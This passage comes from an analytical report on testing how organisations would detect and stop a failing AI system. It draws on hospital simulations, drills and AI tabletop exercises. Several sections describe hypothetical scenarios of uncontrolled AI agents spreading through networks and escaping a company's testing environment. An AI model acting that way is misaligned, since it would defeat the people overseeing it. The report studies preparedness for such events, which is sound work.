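Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of that time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An observer who treated every pause as a delay would therefore have marked down some of the successful participants.

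### Suspicion and how long it lasts

The programmers resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks were better at exposing the defects and they understood the results more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant concluded from the feedback that there might be "a trap in the questions". In this respect the second round was like an exercise whose participants know that trouble is coming, so the first round is probably a better guide to how programmers perform on an ordinary day.

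The effect of suspicion may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six participants, and Dissanayake and colleagues regard it as suggestive. If the pattern holds, a company that runs an exercise the week after a real AI failure could get an unusually good result, so it would do better to wait until the system has worked normally for a while.

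More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation choosing people to supervise an agent should therefore probably give more weight to knowledge of the work the agent does than to enthusiasm about the tools.

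The two experiments differ too much for the gap between the physicians' 83% and the programmers' 39% to show that people overstate what they would do. The physicians judged extreme doses in their own specialty, while the programmers faced defects that the researchers had designed to be hard to notice. Even among the programming tasks, the share of silent defects resolved ranged from 8% to 75%. Either result could have been much higher or lower with different errors, so neither is a general rate at which people catch AI mistakes.

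The programmers also had less at stake than people at work. One said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would otherwise have checked more carefully. But an employee with 30 pieces of AI output to approve before lunch has less time for each than the participants did. It is therefore hard to predict whether employees would do better or worse than the participants.

### From individuals to organisations

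The strongest finding about individuals is that they act differently when warned. The stall experiment shows this especially clearly because the same pilots faced the same emergency with and without a warning. The evidence on over-reliance on AI is less settled. Physicians caught most gross errors and programmers missed most subtle ones, which suggests that human oversight depends heavily on how obvious an error is. Managers who have seen staff catch a few absurd outputs therefore have little reason to expect them to catch plausible ones.

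These findings are limited evidence of an organisation's readiness, because the experiments gave participants much of what an organisation has to provide. The pilots were at the controls, the programmers could edit the faulty code themselves, and the physicians needed no login or permission to answer a question. None of them had to find out who was allowed to suspend an AI system, as staff might if a refund agent failed in the evening.

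Colleagues can also make up for each other's weaknesses. NLR notes that people differ greatly in how strongly they react to surprise, and that one crew member can help another to manage it. The incidents it reviewed include a landing in which a student pilot froze and the captain had to take over. But it warns that cooperation may suffer if one pilot is struggling and the other doesn't realise it. Testing either pilot alone in a simulator would not show which would happen.

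An organisation may be much better than its members at noticing a problem. Suppose 20 employees each see one of the retailer's wrong refunds, and each has a 10% chance of suspecting the agent. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one suspects it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if all 20 are looking at the same dashboard, and it shows that the agent is working normally, it may reassure them all. In the extreme case, where they all reach the same judgement, the chance falls to 10%.

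Even at 88%, the employee who suspects the agent has to persuade somebody. The other 19 have seen nothing wrong, and the supervisor may reasonably ask why only one person is worried. The employee may also decide a single odd refund isn't worth reporting, and instead correct it and take the next call.

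## Simulations in working organisations

An employee who suspects that an AI system is failing needs someone to tell, a way to reach them and, eventually, someone who can stop the system. Hospitals have tested a similar chain of communication by staging emergencies in working areas, often unannounced, and tracking the call for help. Most of the measured results come from these exercises, although the US nuclear regulator also publishes some.

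### Cardiac arrests without notice

*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes 74 no-notice simulations over 24 months at a public hospital in New York. Staff learned from monthly emails that simulations would take place, but not when or where. A mannequin went into cardiac arrest on the labour ward, in the emergency department or, once, in the hospital lobby. The people on duty responded as if the emergency were real and had to find their own equipment. Most runs lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and a debriefing followed.

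The researchers identified 106 distinct latent safety threats, or 1.43 per simulation. Of these, 41 concerned resources and systems, 36 technical skills, 21 equipment and 8 medication. The most common problem with resources and systems was that nobody assigned roles (27 times). Teams had no clear leader 15 times, and too many people crowded round the patient 12 times. Staff who respond to cardiac arrests know that a team needs a leader, and in a discussion they would almost certainly say so. But on most wards the team members come from all over the hospital, change with each shift and arrive one by one, whereas in a tabletop exercise they would sit down together and introduce themselves first.

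Some safeguards were documented but not in place. One cart of breathing equipment had no breathing tubes, although they appeared on its signed stocking list. Anyone who checked the list during a tabletop exercise would have been reassured. Similarly, a company's signed access review could wrongly record that the evening supervisor can suspend an AI agent.

*In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2023) describes 36 unannounced simulations at four Danish hospitals. The researchers counted only system errors, such as missing equipment or a faulty alarm, and left out mistakes in treatment. They found 30 errors and judged that 25 directly affected treatment. Fifteen of these delayed an action, six forced staff to find a workaround and four made staff skip a step. The researchers thought the hospitals could have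 prevented all but one of the 30 errors.

The study wasn't designed to look for system errors, and the debriefers discussed them only if staff brought them up, so there may have been more errors than were reported. But one hospital had trouble with alarms on its telephones, while others with newer software did not, and this may have raised the average considerably.

### Messages that went astray

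Fourteen of the 30 Danish errors involved raising the alarm or passing it on, and in three more, lifts failed to give responders priority. A discussion would probably have missed many of these failed handoffs because participants can simply say they would call for help.

In one hospital's simulation, the emergency call didn't override ordinary phone calls, which delayed the response. A technician testing the phones at a quiet moment might have missed the fault, because it appears only when somebody is already on the line. In another simulation, the alarm gave the wrong location, so the team went to the wrong place. A tabletop exercise might not reveal this error, because the facilitator tells everyone where the patient is.

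Bentley and colleagues found that a bedside button labelled "Code Blue", the hospital's term for a cardiac arrest, called the nursing station instead of the cardiac arrest team. The hospital removed the label. In a discussion, a nurse would have said that she would press the button, and her colleagues would have agreed without discovering the fault. The researchers also saw poor handoffs of leadership from the staff who had started treatment to the arriving team.

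Sometimes a request reached the right person, but that person couldn't fulfil it. *In-situ Interprofessional Perinatal Drills* (Greer, Haischer-Rollo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated birth of twins that moved through a US naval hospital, from a remote part of the building to the operating room. Trainee anaesthetists asked for equipment such as a machine that delivers blood quickly. Their colleagues didn't know where to find it, or didn't know the code for the locked room where the hospital kept it. A discussion would have missed these problems, because asking for the equipment would have counted as getting it.

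The clearest example of a failure between two departments comes from a London children's hospital unit. *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of severe bleeding that ran in the intensive care unit and the blood laboratory at once, with cameras in both. The laboratory completed all 14 steps on its checklist, while the intensive care unit completed 30% of its 15. Staff then collected the wrong unit of blood from the refrigerator. If the laboratory had rehearsed alone, it could have correctly concluded that it was ready. The hospital changed its rules so that laboratory staff could hand blood directly to intensive care staff.

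A discussion could still have exposed some of these problems. In one Danish simulation, staff carried no telephones and the patient's room had none. A facilitator might have discovered this in a discussion, but would have had to think to ask what staff would use to make a call.

These failures are more relevant to AI than most hospital findings are, because an alert about a refund agent also has to reach a busy person through software. The retailer's supervisor might miss the alert because she is on a call, or forward it to a supplier's address where it only opens a routine ticket.

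### Patients who were actors

Health departments have sent actors into hospitals and clinics posing as patients. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 such visits to emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. The actors had a cough and a reddened eye, and said they had tried to save a sick duck in Central Park. Staff were supposed to suspect avian influenza, give the patient a mask and move them to a separate room.

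They did both in 44 visits (60%). Staff asked about recent travel in 58 visits, but they asked at triage about contact with sick animals in only seven. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that facilities designed their questions for infections brought from abroad and haven't fully adapted them to one that spreads within the country. A company that prepared for data leaks could make the same mistake if its staff responded to every AI problem by asking only whether data had leaked.

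The actor told the clinician about the duck even if nobody asked. Even so, staff recognised the risk of avian influenza in only 45 of 71 visits, and informed the infection control team, or planned to, in 40 of 73.

In 51 visits, the first person the patient met was a security guard, receptionist or registrar. An organiser could easily leave these staff out of a tabletop exercise, along with the retailer's complaints staff, who may be the first to hear about a faulty agent.

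Patients who reached a separate room did so after a median of 11 minutes, close to the target of 10. But this figure excludes the 21 patients who never reached one. If they are counted as slower than everyone else, the median for all 73 is between 11 and 19 minutes. An organisation that averages its response times only over the exercises in which somebody responded will likewise overstate how quickly it responds.

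The facilities had volunteered, and each had a coordinator who knew about the drill and received a page of information about avian influenza. Other staff may also have heard about it. These conditions would tend to make the results better than they would be on an ordinary day.

*Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reported better results from an earlier series of drills in New York City. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 74 of 95 drills (78%), though patients waited between 0 and 47 minutes for a mask. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 71 of the 81 drills in which they asked about travel, but in only 3 of the 14 in which they didn't. Asking may have prompted the response, or more careful staff may have done both.

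Nineteen of the 49 hospitals (39%) failed at least one drill. Most hospitals had two drills, and if each had the same 22% chance of failing each time, about 39% would fail at least once (1 − 0.78² ≈ 0.39). The results therefore don't suggest that a few bad hospitals accounted for the failures, and a single pass is weak evidence that a hospital is ready.

Pass rates also depend on what counts as a pass. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports that community health centres in the same city passed 49 of 50 drills. To pass, staff only had to give the patient a mask or refer them to the medical team as possibly infectious. This was an easier test, though the centres may also have been very good.

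### Why the counts differ

Published rates of latent safety threats differ too much for an organisation to compare its own number with a typical figure. Two other programmes show the range. Couto, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training*, ran scheduled simulations in an emergency department in São Paulo. The New Zealand programme covered in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* holds half-day courses in hospitals, each with three simulations.

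| Programme | Simulations | Threats | Per simulation | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 201 | 44 | 0.2 | Threats that staff and trainers identified in debriefings |
| Stærk and colleagues | 36 | 30 | 0.8 | System errors only |
| Couto and colleagues | 49 | 56 | 1.1 | Threats on a checklist, including gaps in skill |
| Bentley and colleagues | 74 | 106 | 1.4 | Distinct threats after removing repeats, including gaps in skill |
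| New Zealand courses | 201 | 885 | 4.4 | Threats that local organisers entered in a structured form |

The highest rate is about 20 times the lowest, but New Zealand's hospitals are unlikely to be 20 times as dangerous as a London intensive care unit. The New Zealand hospitals probably had a lower threshold for recording a threat, and a form with drop-down menus that prompted staff to do so. Similarly, if the retailer found two threats in its first simulation and six in its second, its observers might just have become better at spotting them.

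Advance notice doesn't seem to remove problems with teamwork. Staff in São Paulo received reading on the week's topic beforehand, and the simulations took place at fixed hours, yet 12 of the 56 threats concerned teamwork, such as having no leader or no clear roles. A company that can't run an unannounced exercise could still learn something about roles and handoffs from a scheduled one, but not about whether anyone would notice the failure.

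Nearly all these programmes are biased towards quiet periods, because organisers call off a simulation when real patients need the staff or the room. Couto and colleagues cancelled 9 of 58 planned scenarios and scheduled the rest for times when they expected few patients. Emergencies interrupted 6 of the 36 Danish simulations. These precautions are right, but hospitals therefore rarely test themselves when they are under the most strain. The retailer would probably also avoid the week before Christmas, when staff have the least time to question an unusual refund.

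### Second exercises

Some organisations have repeated a simulation to see whether they improved. The four Swiss hospital pharmacies in *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* did much better on average in their second exercise, but their individual results are more informative than the average.

| Pharmacy | Disaster plan before the first exercise | Expected actions completed, first and second exercise | Minutes to gather a crisis team, first and second exercise |
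|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 62%, 75% | 50, 5 |
| B | No | 66%, 83% | Never, 4 |
| C | No | 76%, 91% | 15, 5 |
| D | Yes | 71%, 85% | 5, 5 |

The average of 23 minutes to form a team in the first exercise understates the problem because it excludes pharmacy B, which never formed one. Pharmacy D, which had a plan and had already held a tabletop exercise, gathered its team in five minutes at the first attempt but otherwise did no better than the rest. With only one such pharmacy, this is only weak evidence that planning and discussion can settle who should meet and when without making people much better at the work that follows.

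The staff can't simply have memorised the answers, because the first exercise concerned a road accident and the second a terrorist attack, and only the chief pharmacist knew in advance that there would be a second. But staff had seen from the first how an exercise worked and what the assessors looked for. The assessors, one of whom was the chief pharmacist, also knew which exercise they were scoring.

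A more serious weakness is that all four pharmacies ran the scenarios in the same order. Their scores rose by 13, 17, 15 and 14 percentage points. Such similar gains could mean that the exercises worked equally well everywhere, but an easier second scenario would produce the same pattern. If two pharmacies had started with the terrorist attack, the researchers could have distinguished between these explanations. The COVID-19 pandemic also reached Switzerland between the two exercises at pharmacies C and D, giving their staff practice in a real emergency.

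The fall in the time taken to gather a team is more convincing than the rise in the overall score. The three pharmacies that wrote a plan between the exercises all gathered a team within five minutes the second time. Communication improved but remained weak. In the second exercise, staff still didn't repeat messages back to show they had understood, and managers didn't ask for reports on tasks they had delegated. One pharmacy held a third exercise six months later under a different leader. The researchers say it kept its gains but don't give the figures.

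Greer and colleagues also ran their simulation twice, about six months apart. Teams completed 75% of the critical actions in the first round and 89% in the second. Only 15 of the 45 people in the second round had taken part in the first, so individual practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The hospital had also fixed some problems between rounds, for example by moving the blood-delivery machine out of its locked room. However, the second score comes from only six checklists, compared with 25 in the first round.

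### Whether the threats later cause harm

A simulation could expose many flaws that would never have hurt anyone. Knight and colleagues tested this by comparing the 44 threats from their simulations with 1,946 incidents that staff in the same intensive care unit had reported over eight years. Only 24 incidents (about 1%) resembled a threat from a simulation, and 34 of the 44 threats never appeared in an incident report.

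The two methods cover different kinds of work, so this is less discouraging than it first appears. Of the 806 incidents that the researchers could classify, 64% concerned medication, often errors in drug records, compared with 7% of the threats. A simulated cardiac arrest isn't designed to find careless record-keeping during routine work. Incident reporting is also voluntary, and staff fail to report most incidents. They are especially unlikely to report that a colleague didn't know how to use a defibrillator.

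Some of the unmatched threats may never have caused an incident because the hospital fixed them in time, and others may have been harmless. The study can't separate these explanations, and a hospital that corrects every threat it finds can't learn which ones would have caused incidents. The study also can't show whether simulations predict the worst outcomes, because only one of the 1,946 incidents caused permanent harm or death.

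The matches also need careful interpretation because several of the incidents, including three failures of the emergency buzzer, happened before the simulation. The organisers based their scenarios on real events, so some overlap was likely.

Later incidents are better evidence. After the simulation in which staff collected the wrong blood, a real child received blood intended for another child. In a different simulation, staff found that the unit had run out of the lines used to measure carbon dioxide in a patient's breath. The hospital changed how it ordered supplies, but three similar incidents followed, which showed that the problem was real and that the change hadn't fixed it.

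For the retailer, then, incident reports and simulations can't replace each other. A log of complaints would show which wrong answers a chatbot gives every week, but a simulation is more likely to expose what would go wrong in a failure that hasn't happened yet.

### From finding to fixing

Three months after their courses, the New Zealand hospitals had resolved 28% of the threats overall, but the rate varied greatly with the type of threat. (The table omits five threats that fitted none of these types.)

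| Type of threat | Threats | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 46 | 48% |
| Environment, such as room layout | 33 | 42% |
| Organisational | 19 | 32% |
| Tasks, such as following a protocol | 51 | 27% |
| Staff | 47 | 23% |
| Teamwork | 77 | 12% |

Teamwork threats were the most common and the least often resolved. The study's abstract groups organisational threats with teamwork threats, but hospitals resolved the organisational ones slightly more often than average. There were only 19 organisational threats, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

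In interviews, staff said they could deal with a problem inside their own department but struggled when it involved another one. One nurse asked the head of radiology about protective aprons and received no reply. An emergency physician said nobody was responsible for acting on the list of threats, so some of them got lost. The odds that a hospital had resolved a threat were about 20% lower for each extra 100 beds, perhaps because staff in small hospitals know whom to ask.

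Hospitals resolved 32% of the threats that the researchers rated extreme and 26% of those rated moderate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals never saw these ratings, so they weren't ignoring a warning, but the result suggests that people fix the threats that are easiest to fix.

The real rate could be lower than 28%, because the researchers obtained follow-up reports for only 20 of 67 courses and the organisers themselves judged whether a threat was resolved. If the other courses resolved nothing, the rate would be 9% of all 885 threats. The eventual rate may be higher, though, because three months is a short time to rebuild a room or agree on a protocol between departments.

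Other programmes report more success, partly because they define it differently. Bentley and colleagues say that their hospital mitigated all 106 threats. For many of the skill gaps, mitigation meant extra teaching, and the researchers don't show that later teams chose a leader more often. Greer and colleagues used a stricter test by repeating the simulation. By then the hospital had dealt with 10 of the 34 original threats (29%).

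Feedback from outside an organisation can help its staff get problems fixed. *Outreach simulation for system improvement* describes a children's resuscitation programme in Queensland that sends each hospital a written summary of its problems. Several local educators said the summary gave them the authority to push for action on an issue others had disregarded. The New Zealand researchers put this programme's resolution rate at around 45%, but warn that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

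Simulation findings seem to lead to more practical corrections than incident reports do. In the London unit, about half of the incidents led to no action plan, and 62% of the planned actions were communications to staff, such as reminders and emails. After simulations, 55% of the improvements were changes to equipment or resources and only 5% were communications. This may be because people who have just spent three minutes looking for the keys to a drug cupboard are less likely to accept a reminder as the solution.

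The most important findings from a simulated AI failure are likely to be hard to fix, because they cross departments or involve a supplier. The retailer's IT team can change a supervisor's access rights in a day, but getting the supplier to answer its phone in the evening may mean renegotiating a contract. Each finding therefore needs an owner with enough authority to resolve it and a date for repeating the failed step.

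### Nuclear plants, banks and software companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the security of each nuclear power plant every three years with a mock attack. Its inspectors first hold tabletop drills around a model of the site to look for weak points, and use the results to write the attack scenarios. Some weeks later, a trained team carries out the attack with simulated weapons while the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* covers 38 exercises in 2024, including some at a nuclear fuel facility. Of these, 34 were effective, none was ineffective, and four were indeterminate because something had distorted the result too much to judge it.

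An exercise can be indeterminate even if the guards win, for instance if they use methods that weren't in their training or the site's plan. This makes sense when the aim is to test the plan. But an organisation that wanted to know how its people would cope might count the same improvisation as a success.

Plants know when the attack will come, so 34 out of 38 reflects how guards perform when they expect one. The public report doesn't describe what went wrong in individual exercises. But in a later background paper, the NRC says that mock attacks still expose weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans", even after two decades of inspections. The paper mentions one example of what inspectors learned, which led to advice to plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other. Tabletop drills come before the mock attacks, so some weaknesses presumably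 escape the drills as well, though the NRC doesn't count them.

The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, recommended in 2025 that plants run these exercises themselves. Plants know their own sites best, but they would have a conflict of interest in testing themselves. An AI supplier would have the same conflict if it wrote the scenario for testing how its customers respond to its failures.

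Besides these security exercises, plants and the authorities around them practise for accidents, and FEMA evaluates how well state and local governments are prepared. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), FEMA then judged each site mainly by exercises held every two years. Its *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* page offers annual reports on the programme. An evaluated exercise matters more in this programme than in most companies, because a regulator relies on the result.

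Some banks and software companies test their live systems. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, hired testers imitate real attackers against a bank's live systems, and few of the bank's staff know about the test. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Both practices resemble an AI failure more closely than a simulated cardiac arrest does, since most of the response takes place on screens.

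A company could copy the deliberate outage by switching off an AI tool for an hour and checking whether staff can still do the work by hand. This would test the loss of a service but not the harder case of wrong output that looks normal. To test that case, the retailer could plant a few false refunds among the real ones and set the payment system to hold them so that no money is sent. The refunds would look like ordinary work to the evening shift, and the observers could time how long it took anyone to question a refund for an item the customer had kept.

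## AI exercises held so far and surveys of readiness

Governments and AI companies have begun to hold exercises about AI, but those with published accounts were discussions or close to it. Participants had to argue, advise and make decisions, sometimes under time pressure. Judging by the organisers' accounts, nobody had to stop an AI system or get a supplier to stop one.

### Exercises with industry

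In June 2024 the US civilian cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), held a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 experts took part, from the US and other governments and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) describes it as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, though it was a tabletop exercise. A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks said it let participants discuss current threats and "hypothesize" about future ones.

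The most concrete benefit was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. This is useful because missing contacts were a common problem in RAND's public health tabletops. The exercise couldn't show whether those people would answer the phone at night, but CISA could easily check by calling them one night without warning.

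A second tabletop tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents jointly. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI among the participants. Discussion suits a draft because participants can point out problems, such as data sharing that a company's lawyer would not approve. One of CISA's aims was to examine companies' response procedures, but a tabletop examines only what companies say those procedures are. CISA's account gives the exercise's aims but no findings, so outsiders can't tell how many faults the draft had.

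An exercise's location can make it look more practical than it is. In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, brought public safety officials to a working emergency operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) reports that they discussed scenarios in which AI delayed or shut down emergency services. The exercise took place where emergency calls arrive, but nobody took a simulated call, so it was not an in situ simulation.

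Smaller organisations can use HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop in which players draw a random AI incident and then random injects. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model played it instead of people. A small group may need 20 minutes or more for a game, while the model took less than a minute. Its answers covered the human and institutional side of the incident as well as the technical side. If a model with no staff to work with and no access to a company's systems can give a well-rounded answer, then a good answer in any tabletop is poor evidence that a company could carry it out.

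### Exercises on losing control of AI

The scenarios have become more extreme. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. For two hours, each group played senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the group learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

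Participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted an assertive response to deter China from moving elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They didn't think the government could do both. Some looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Discussion is a good way to produce a useful list of such steps.

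The groups had very different members.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Even so, all four groups raised many of the same concerns, including who was responsible for the attack and how to shut down particular systems. This could mean that the gaps are obvious to anyone who thinks about them, but the organisers also gave every group nearly the same scenario. They hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, so it isn't surprising that every group wanted to know it. RAND analysts also drew up the findings from notes, which covered needs that the discussion only implied as well as those that participants stated.

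Robot Insurgency shows that participants in a discussion can raise doubts about execution. All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a shutdown could be coordinated. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines in case the software was compromised. These doubts were sensible, but nobody tried to reach a manufacturer or switch off a robot, so the exercise couldn't show which were justified.

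Participants can also overlook a problem. All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but only one pointed out that the rogue agent would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed for that coordination. If the organisers had cut off the phones halfway through, the other three groups would have had to face the same problem.

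Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups ready-made playbooks or the ability to identify the attacker quickly. That should show whether better information changes the advice, but it won't show whether the government could get the information in time.

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise that put teams under more pressure by making them respond in real time with incomplete information. Participants at a Washington symposium in April 2025 played US agencies such as the CIA and foreign powers such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and signs that China might have built artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

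The Institute calls this a crisis simulation, but it was closer to a game because the teams didn't carry out their decisions with their own tools. One attendee said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He may be right, but someone who plays an agency for an afternoon doesn't necessarily know what plans it has, so the best way to check would be to ask the agency.

### Hesitation over policy in three European exercises

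The strongest evidence that a tabletop can expose hesitation comes from three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers over two turns.

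In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so ministers have some leverage over the company but also a reason to protect it. Acting against it would mean admitting that their oversight had failed and accepting the economic cost. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This model has few safeguards, and ministers lose the leverage they had in the first turn.

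The officials had reports of the AI-enabled attacks, but no agreed threshold for when such attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis that should trigger an emergency response. According to Shamir and colleagues, the officials therefore spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it.

A tabletop is a reasonable way to study this because ministers respond to a crisis largely by meeting, hearing briefings and arguing. A discussion resembles that work much more than it resembles the work of a refund desk. If senior officials can't agree during a calm exercise on whether they are in a crisis, ministers who lack the same rules would probably have trouble too.

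One reason for caution, however, is that the facilitators had invited the officials to discuss the situation, and no real attack was getting worse while they did so. The published summary gives no timings, so the length of the delay is unknown. The officials were also playing ministers instead of doing their own jobs, and Hollnagel's work suggests that people understand other people's work less accurately than their own.

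Some of the delay may also have been reasonable, because the officials had no independent way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on the developer, which might play down those risks. They also didn't know how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. The organisers could learn how much of the delay came from the missing rule by giving some groups a threshold beforehand and comparing how soon each group made its first decision.

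The organisers also had reason to expect this result. Two of them, Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria, had worked on an earlier RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. It concluded that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. The exercises support that conclusion, but less strongly than if the organisers had not already known about the problem.

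The exercises couldn't show how long decisions would take to carry out. If the ministers had agreed in five minutes to restrict access to FlowGPT, an official would still have had to find someone at the developer with the authority to do it and send an order that the company's lawyers would accept. Someone would also have had to check that the criminals had really lost access. Any of these steps might take an hour or a week, but a tabletop exercise treats them as instantaneous. Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. That presumably reflects the scenario or the officials' experience, since ministers from one country can't negotiate with real allies by themselves.

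Fixing the policy would move the uncertainty from defining a crisis to detecting and reporting one. A government might, for example, adopt a rule that its crisis committee meets whenever AI-enabled attacks disrupt three hospitals within a day. Ministers would no longer have to debate the definition, but somebody would have to learn of the third hospital, establish that AI was involved and call the committee. To test this, the organisers could send realistic reports from three hospitals to the people who normally receive them and see when anyone calls the committee.

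Companies can have the same conflict of interest as the fictional government. If the retailer's head of customer service persuaded the board to buy the refund agent, she may be slow to conclude that the agent is at fault. She might freely admit this risk when discussing another company, but discussing her own would test it better. The best test would be a live exercise in which suspending the agent has a real downside for her.

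### What AI companies have disclosed

In October 2026 Axios reported that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately preparing for a catastrophic AI incident. According to NDTV, the scenarios include a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal testing environment and attackers finding new ways to misuse existing models. Tom's Hardware, in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". "Discuss" suggests a tabletop exercise, but "work through" could mean anything from a longer conversation to a full rehearsal.

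Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that much of the companies' planning for such an incident concerns the political aftermath, including how to brief Congress before it passes laws in anger. Preparing for those briefings would not necessarily make a company faster at finding and stopping its escaped agents. The story relies partly on unnamed insiders, Anthropic declined to comment, and the companies may do much more than they disclose.

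The companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on managing dangerous capabilities, are somewhat firmer than statements to journalists because they are written commitments. According to the *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes incident readiness exercises. But the Institute doesn't describe what staff do in them, how often they take place or what they have revealed.

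Other frameworks specify who makes decisions more clearly than who takes part in exercises. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. It is good to settle this in advance, since the European officials got stuck because they had no similar rule. But committee approval also takes time, and an unannounced exercise could measure how long the committee takes to assemble on a Sunday.

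AI companies could tell outsiders much more about their exercises without revealing sensitive details. For each one, they could publish the type of failure, whether staff had advance warning, what staff had to do and how long they took to stop the system.

### How many organisations could stop an AI system

Most organisations that use AI publish nothing about their exercises, so surveys are the main evidence of how well they have prepared. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, governance and security, surveyed more than 3,400 of them for its AI Pulse Poll. Of these, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

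In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any shutdown process at 20%, but ISACA's own releases don't include that figure, so the 12% is safer to use.

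The results for Europe are similar. Among 681 European professionals, 59% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. The 59% gave no estimate, so the survey doesn't support ISACA's suggestion that most organisations could leave a faulty AI system running for more than half an hour. At the retailer, the IT manager may know that suspending the agent takes two minutes, while the auditor who answers the survey doesn't.

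Still, the ignorance matters, because these people oversee technology as part of their jobs and many would probably help respond to a failure. If the supervisor on the evening shift doesn't know either, finding somebody who does will add to the delay.

At most 12% of respondents have a documented process that is regularly tested, but 32% said "within an hour". If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 of those 32 percentage points, or more than 60% of the people who gave that answer, came from respondents without such a process. Some of them may have stopped a system in a real incident, which would be better evidence than a test. Others may just be assuming that they could shut the system down.

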